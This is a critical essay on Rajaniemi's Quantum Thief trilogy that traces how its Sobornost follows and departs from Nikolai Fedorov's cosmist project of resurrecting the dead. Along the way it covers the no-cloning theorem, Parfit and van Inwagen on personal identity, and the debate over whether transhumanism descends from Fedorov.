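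Rajaniemi's most useful remark about the Sobornost comes from Geek Chocolate's *Hannu Rajaniemi*, an August 2012 interview. When the interviewer described the first novel as very pessimistic about humanity, Rajaniemi answered that the Sobornost and parts of the Oubliette were deliberately pessimistic, as "counter arguments to some of the wilder transhumanist fantasies". He asked what would happen if uploading arrived before artificial intelligence, or if artificial intelligence never arrived. He thought humans with unchanged natures would then live in a digital world "completely incompatible with normal human values", where there could be suffering on a massive scale.

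When Rajaniemi explained what the Sobornost was for, he spoke about uploading and human nature and did not mention Russian philosophy. Interviewers mostly asked about his hero, his physics and his book deal, and none of these five asked about Fedorov, so the omission doesn't show that Fedorov mattered little to him. He also told the embassy that he had enjoyed John Clute's "comprehensive analysis" of *The Quantum Thief*. If he meant the Strange Horizons review, he was praising a critic who had looked for the Russian thinkers behind the novel's names, though he did not say whether Clute had found the right ones.

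### Did transhumanism begin with Fedorov?

Besides talking with Rajaniemi, Stross wrote about Fedorov in a summer 2011 blog post called "Federov's Rapture". The post was about the origins of belief in the singularity, a future point at which machine intelligence would transform the world beyond prediction. He called Fedorov's writings "one of the taproots of Extropian thought" in the introduction, which readers of the forum LessWrong quoted in the thread *[LINK] Charlie Stross*. Boing Boing (2011) brought the argument to a wider audience on 2 July and asked whether transhumanism was a rationalist theory or a "bizarre off-shoot of Russian Orthodox Christianity".

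By then, *The Quantum Thief* had been out for nine months. Gwern does not say which of the two novelists brought up cosmism first, and Rajaniemi may have prompted some of Stross's interest in it.

Most of the LessWrong readers who objected thought Stross was using guilt by association. One asked whether all geometers must be vegetarians because Pythagoras was. Another pointed out that Fedorov's religion would matter only if modern transhumanists shared some of his mistaken beliefs. These are fair replies to anyone who uses an idea's origins to discredit it, but they don't settle whether Stross was right about the origins.

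Gwern disagrees, arguing that hardly anyone in the West could have read Fedorov while transhumanism was taking shape. Medzibrodszky names *What Was Man Created For?*, edited by Elisabeth Koutaissoff and Marilyn Minto, as the most comprehensive English translation, and it came out only in 1990. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane and the physicist J. D. Bernal had already described remade human beings in the 1920s, and Robert Ettinger had launched the movement to freeze the dead in the 1960s. Gwern finds no trace of Fedorov in any of them. He adds that Koutaissoff and Minto don't mention any influence on the West, though they had every reason to.

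He also argues, less convincingly, that readers of the trilogy would have recognised its cosmism if their own movement had descended from it. But people often know little about where their beliefs come from, so the readers' ignorance shows only that nobody was teaching them about Fedorov. Fedorov did get some mention on the Extropians list, where scerir's message replied to someone else's reference to him. But that was in 2001, when the list already had a settled outlook, and its members were discussing him as a new discovery.

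A defender of Stross could argue that Fedorov's ideas spread indirectly, without translations of his work. The rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky met Fedorov at sixteen, and George Young told Elhefnawy that most Russian commentators credit Fedorov with much of Tsiolkovsky's interest in space flight. But the idea that spread this way was mainly the plan to leave the Earth. Fedorov's distinctive idea, the duty to resurrect one's ancestors, is missing from the Western writers on Gwern's list. Elhefnawy calls Fedorov a clear forerunner of transhumanism, but says that Tipler arrived at universal resurrection without relying on him. Two people can evidently reach the same strange idea separately, so a resemblance between cosmism and transhumanism is poor evidence that one descends from the other.

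New Lines Magazine's *The Russian Ascetic Who Reached for Immortality* still makes the claim, placing the "genesis" of transhumanism in Fedorov's bare room. But Black Belt News Network reports that in 2024 the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the intellectual historian Emile Torres traced a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism to Anglo-American eugenics. In the same article, Stross attributes these ideologies to former Christians who "reinvent religion", which would explain them without any influence from Fedorov.

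According to Gwern, Rajaniemi does not endorse Stross's theory and presents cosmism as a much later influence. Gwern thinks cosmism helps the trilogy because it is foreign. The Sobornost believe in something other than Western transhumanism, so readers cannot simply take the side they already favour. He calls cosmism "only a dash" of seasoning in the books, but in that passage he is listing what is useful to know before reading, not judging how much the plot depends on cosmism.

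His explanation seems to conflict with what Rajaniemi told Geek Chocolate, because if the Sobornost is a counter-argument to transhumanist fantasies, it cannot be wholly foreign to transhumanism. The two statements can both be true if Rajaniemi took the technology, and the danger he saw in it, from the transhumanists around him, and a reason for using it on everyone from Fedorov.

### Lenin's ghost

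After the trilogy, Rajaniemi wrote about the dead again, this time without computers, in *Summerland* (2018), a spy novel set in 1938 in which Britain has discovered and colonised the afterlife. When he described the project to Locus in 2014, he said he had found "a very rich seam of historical facts" about nineteenth-century spiritualism. He was interested in how scientists had connected it with Darwin's theory of evolution, and mathematicians with the fourth dimension. Shelf Awareness (2018) describes the novel's Soviet Union as governed by "a manmade god called the Presence".

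The Presence began as Lenin's ghost. According to the Strange Horizons review, the Soviets keep merging the souls of newly dead Russians into it, and the resulting mind runs the planned economy. Peter Bloom, a dead British agent who spies for the Soviets, hopes to join it because he thinks the British afterlife has made life meaningless. In John Jarrold's *Ken MacLeod Quote for Summerland by Hannu Rajaniemi* (2018), the novelist Ken MacLeod described the premise as Bolsheviks who "have turned Lenin literally into a god".

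That sounds much like the God-builders, a group of Bolsheviks around Anatoly Lunacharsky and Maxim Gorky who wanted socialism to become a religion with humanity as its god. Gray wrote about them in *The Immortalization Commission*, which is named after the commission responsible for preserving Lenin's corpse. The other half of the book is about British psychical researchers. *Summerland* combines the same two subjects, so Gray's influence may be stronger there than anywhere in the trilogy.

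Rajaniemi spoke about this history in *The Spirit Singularity*, a talk at the Long Now Foundation on 10 July 2018 (Rajaniemi, 2018). According to the programme, the talk would cover spirit-powered sewing machines, "the four-dimensional geometry of Lenin's tomb", and what such Victorian obsessions reveal about the present fascination with intelligent machines and immortality. Neither the programme nor the Strange Horizons review mentions Fedorov or the God-builders.

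Fedorov would have disliked the Presence, since he wanted to bring the dead back as separate people. The Soviets in *Summerland* merge the souls of the dead into Lenin's to improve the state's planning, and they don't bring anyone back.

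## Where does the Sobornost follow Fedorov, and where does it break with him?

The Sobornost shares Fedorov's goal and much of his reasoning. Both hold that death is an evil and that the living must undo it for everyone. They differ most over how to treat the people they save.

| | Common Task (Fedorov) | Great Common Task (the Sobornost) |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the work | All the living, learned and unlearned together | Gogols, under seven Founders |
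| Who returns | Everyone who has died | Everyone who has died; the living become uploads too |
| By what means | Rebuilding bodies from scattered particles | Scanning brains, simulating the past, copying the results |
| How the raised stand to those who raise them | As parents to their children | As property to its owners |
| The enemy | Death, and nature as a blind force | Death, and chance in the laws of physics |

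### Fathers, sons and owners

Chen comes close to Fedorov's idea of a good son. Fedorov expected grief for dead parents to start the work, and Chen vows to defeat death after his father's murder. Fedorov also expected this grief to unite people, because everyone loses parents, but Chen's grief became the password that secures his power. And Fedorov wanted people to resurrect their closest kin first, but Chen's parents are still dead after centuries of the Task.

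Fedorov's sons could fulfil their duty to their ancestors, since the work would end once they had resurrected the first generation of human beings. The Founders may be unable to finish. If their wants make them who they are, as *Review Of The Quantum Thief Trilogy* argues, each is "condemned to want the same things, forever", even after overcoming death.

Like Fedorov, the Founders demand a child's duty to a parent, but they demand it for themselves. Fedorov wanted sons to repay the dead, who can do nothing for themselves, while *xiao*, the reverence built into every gogol, makes the Sobornost's minds repay Founders who are alive and need no rescue. According to TV Tropes, the Sobornost treats only the original of a mind as a person and its later copies as slaves whom it may alter at will. Fedorov wrote that no society is adult if it "cannot make do without surveillance, coercion, and punishment"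 (Chepurin and Dubilet's translation), and the Dilemma Prison uses all three.

The Sobornost seems to follow Fedorov in wanting to raise all the historical dead, but it excludes the people its own method kills. In The Berliner's *Resurrection for everyone*, an interviewer asked Anton Vidokle, an artist who makes films about cosmism, whether Fedorov would have resurrected Hitler. Vidokle thought he would probably have said "either everybody or nobody". Each time the hsien-kus correct a simulation, they kill the conscious people in it, and a consistent follower of Fedorov would have to add those people to the list of the dead. The hsien-kus avoid this by ruling that their victims never really existed, because otherwise their method would add people to the list faster than it recovered them.

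### Dust, data and dice

Fedorov wanted to bring the dead back in their bodies. Vidokle thinks that people who treat the mind as software have revived the medieval division between soul and body, and that for the cosmists nobody can restore the spirit without reconstructing the body. The Sobornost makes this division, and TV Tropes describes it as holding all matter in disdain. Still, the hsien-kus' plan to store the entire Earth resembles the thinking of Fedorov, a librarian who, according to Vidokle, wanted museums to collect everything because bringing back the past would require it.

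Fedorov would have objected to the hsien-kus' plan to take the Earth apart. He saw the whole planet as a cemetery and wanted people to live near their dead. Chepurin and Dubilet draw attention to his complaint that when capitalism drove peasants from the land, it took their means of living and also cut them off from the ashes of their ancestors, and so from their duty. Fedorov called this "expatriation". An upload in a guberniya has no ancestral ground, and the hsien-kus would have expatriated everyone else by destroying the Earth.

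The Sobornost's hatred of quantum physics looks like Rajaniemi's own addition, but it follows fairly naturally from Fedorov's struggle against blind nature. Fedorov called nature a "death-bearing force" because it acts without purpose. Quantum events lack purpose too, and on the usual account nothing determines their outcomes. Quantum information also can't be copied for backup, and the Founders regard anything without a backup as already half lost. Orion's Arm's *Book Review*, written for an online science fiction project, describes their aim as removing "all uncertainty from the Universe".

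Reimer (2020), in *Book Review*, quotes a passage from *The Fractal Prince* that describes the Task as ending "quantum filth", "taking the dice from God's hand" (an allusion to Einstein's remark that God does not play dice), and creating a new universe inside the guberniyas, where the dead can live again free of "the laws written down by a mad god". The last phrase breaks clearly with Fedorov, who blamed nature's cruelty on its blindness and on human idleness, and believed that God wanted people to put it right. He even called the Common Task natural, "created in us by nature itself", since human beings are the part of nature that can think. Chen's Sobornost discards God's work and starts again, rather than finishing it as Fedorov wanted.

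### An illustration: Anna

An invented case shows how much Fedorov's programme and the Sobornost's differ in practice. Anna, a baker, dies in 2050 after living about 20,000 days, a few years before uploading begins. She leaves a daughter, some photographs, and letters that describe perhaps 200 of those days.

For Fedorov, bringing Anna back would be her daughter's duty first, but everyone would share it. Researchers would look for the particles of Anna's body, identify them by the traces she left in them, and rebuild her. She would wake in a living body, with her daughter there to meet her, and then help bring back her own mother.

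The Sobornost has no scan of Anna's brain, so the hsien-kus would have to work from what she left behind. They would simulate her town with conscious people in it, including an Anna, and compare the result with the letters. If a letter mentioned a quarrel that this Anna never had, they would erase the town and run it again. Eventually they would get an Anna who matched every document. But many Annas could match 200 days of letters and differ on the other 19,800 days, and the hsien-kus would have no way to tell which was right. They would keep one and could copy her a thousand times, with *xiao* built in, and put the copies to work.

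A zoku would say that Anna had not come back at all. The zoku do accept return from death, and according to TV Tropes they readily give a dead member a new body if enough of the member's jewels survive. These jewels hold quantum states entangled with those of the other members, so the entangled systems share a state that separate descriptions of each one cannot capture. For the zoku, a person's identity lies in such states, and the Sobornost's Anna has none of the original's. They would say the same if the Sobornost had scanned Anna's brain while she was alive, because it stores only what it can copy, which excludes these states.

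### Why nobody can copy an unknown quantum state

The zoku's objection relies on the no-cloning theorem, which William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and independently Dennis Dieks, published in 1982. A short proof uses the inner product, a number that measures how much two quantum states overlap. It is 1 if the states are identical and 0 if they are orthogonal, meaning that a suitable measurement can always tell them apart. Quantum mechanics requires every process in an isolated system to preserve inner products, so no such process can make two possible starting states more or less alike.

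Suppose that a machine could copy two states, *a* and *b*, whose inner product is *x*. It starts with the original and a blank system, and it ends with two systems in the original's state:

- *a* and a blank become *a* and *a*
- *b* and a blank become *b* and *b*

The inner product of two joint states is the product of the inner products of their parts. If the two states to be copied have inner product *x*, the joint inner product before copying is *x* times 1, since the blank is the same in both cases. After copying, it is *x* times *x*. The process must preserve the inner product, so *x* = *x*², which means *x* is 0 or 1. One machine can therefore copy both states only if they are orthogonal or identical. Letting the machine's own parts end up in different states does not help, because that can only reduce the overlap after copying.

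For example, a vertically polarised photon and a horizontally polarised one have an inner product of 0, which equals its own square, so a single machine can copy both. A vertical photon and one polarised at 45 degrees have an inner product of about 0.71, which doesn't equal its square of about 0.5, so no machine can copy both perfectly. Ordinary computers don't have this problem because the 0 and 1 of a digital file are always distinguishable, so the Sobornost can copy gogols as often as it likes.

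Rajaniemi told Locus that he got both the first novel's title and the zoku from the no-cloning theorem. He had wondered what a gentleman thief could steal in a society with plenty of everything, and realised that quantum information might still be scarce. The zoku came from the idea that "their scarce resource is shared entanglement". He described the theorem as saying that nobody can ever perfectly duplicate a quantum state, and that trying to do so destroys it. This is a fair summary for an interview, but the theorem applies only to unknown states, since someone who knows how to prepare a state can prepare it again. The destruction comes from measurement, which generally changes the state being measured.

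The theorem also allows a quantum state to move from one place to another, as long as the original does not survive. In *The Causal Angel*, Jean considers whether the zoku might send Mieli to Saturn through a Realmgate, which would turn her into quantum information and transmit her at nearly the speed of light. So the zoku can accept the loss of every atom in a traveller's body, but they object to a process that could leave two travellers.

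### What the theorem leaves open

The no-cloning theorem shows that the Sobornost cannot copy an unknown quantum state. To conclude that it cannot copy Anna, the zoku must also assume that Anna is a quantum state, or at least cannot exist without a particular one. A physicist can accept the proof and still reject this assumption, because it is a claim about persons.

There is a good reason to reject its strictest form: the exact quantum state of a living brain changes with every movement of its atoms, so if Anna were one such state she would not last a second. The zoku could reply that she is the whole unbroken development of the state. But then she would remain the same person mainly because of that continuity, which people believed in long before quantum mechanics.

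The philosopher Peter van Inwagen defended this objection in "The Possibility of Resurrection" (1978). He imagined monks who claim to own a manuscript in St Augustine's handwriting. They admit that it burned in 457 but say that God re-created it the following year. Van Inwagen answered that the new manuscript could only be a perfect duplicate, because Augustine's hand never touched it. He held the same about dead people, even if they were reassembled from their own atoms. If he is right, the objection defeats Fedorov's plan as well as the Sobornost's.

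Derek Parfit took a very different view in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a scanner that records every cell of a traveller, destroys the body and sends the record to Mars, where another machine builds a replica from new matter. A later model of the scanner leaves the traveller alive on Earth, but with a damaged heart that will soon kill him. He and the replica cannot both be the same person as the original traveller, because they would then be the same person as each other. Parfit concluded that identity matters less than people suppose, and that what matters is that someone in the future has the right connections to one's memories, intentions and character. The replica on Mars has those connections.

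On Parfit's view, uploading could give a living person nearly everything that matters in survival, which would greatly weaken the zoku's objection. When the pellegrini tells Mieli that her copies "are all you", she would be literally wrong, but right that a copy preserves what matters. Parfit's view doesn't give the pellegrini a right to own those copies.

The hsien-kus' reconstructed Anna does much worse. For Parfit, resembling the earlier mind is not enough, because a real memory must come from the experience it records. The new Anna's memories of the 200 days in the letters do come from the first Anna's experience, since she lived those days and wrote about them. Her memories of the other 19,800 days come from a simulation that happened not to contradict the evidence. Even people who identify a person with memories rather than quantum states could therefore accept the Sobornost's uploads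 and still doubt that it resurrects anyone.

### Has the Sobornost betrayed Fedorov?

The trilogy can be read as a story of betrayal. Fedorovism begins as a movement to free uploads, but its leaders end up owning more of them than the slavers did. Fedorov wanted the dead to return as parents among their children. He condemned progress for sacrificing some people for the benefit of others, and he would have recognised the same fault in the Sobornost.

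On another reading, the Sobornost shows where a universal and compulsory duty to resurrect must lead. If the Task has to include everyone, nobody may refuse. The Sobornost applies this to the living when it tries to upload the whole Earth by force, and Pellegrini smirks at the refugees who later flee the same fate. Others in the trilogy go willingly. Reimer describes pilgrims who travel to Venus to be uploaded in a collapsing singularity, and who become "mere thoughts" of a greater god. They consent to go in, but nothing suggests that they can later leave.

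Scholars disagree in a similar way about Fedorov himself. The political theorist Sergei Prozorov regards him as partly a precursor of Stalinism, because he wanted to transform life instead of protecting it. Chepurin and Dubilet reply that Fedorov refused to put the living first and rejected coercion. Their reply clears him of wanting anything like the Dilemma Prison, but it does not explain what a united humanity should do about someone who does not want to take part.

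The dead present a harder problem, since nobody can ask Anna whether she wants to return. Fedorov compared resurrection to repaying a debt, and a creditor may decline repayment, so people could resurrect Anna and then ask her. But her refusal would mean something only if she were free to die again, and Fedorov wanted to abolish death. He also believed that the living cannot become immortal without the dead, so one ancestor's refusal would affect everyone. He would probably have answered that nobody restored to a loving family in a world without hunger would want to leave it. That may be true of most people, but the right to refuse is for those who would still want to leave.

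The two readings explain different parts of the Sobornost. Its slavery does not come from Fedorov, since the gogol trade flourished before the Founders had a Task, and the gogols' owners wanted only unpaid labour. Its use of compulsion has more to do with his ideas. Even if the Founders freed every gogol and treated them all as kin, they would still have to upload the unwilling citizens of Mars or accept that some people will die for good. Fedorov's insistence on including everyone creates the same choice, though he hoped that agreement would come first and make force unnecessary.

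The ending supports both readings. *Review Of The Quantum Thief Trilogy* interprets it as the Sobornost continuing the Task in a classical universe, where the no-cloning theorem would not apply and the zoku would lose their argument from physics. The change would not restore Anna's missing 19,800 days or free any gogols. Rajaniemi also does not convert the Founders or prove that their goal is impossible. Jean's motto throughout is that there is always a way out, and the people who escape the Task do so by leaving the universe where the Sobornost pursues it.
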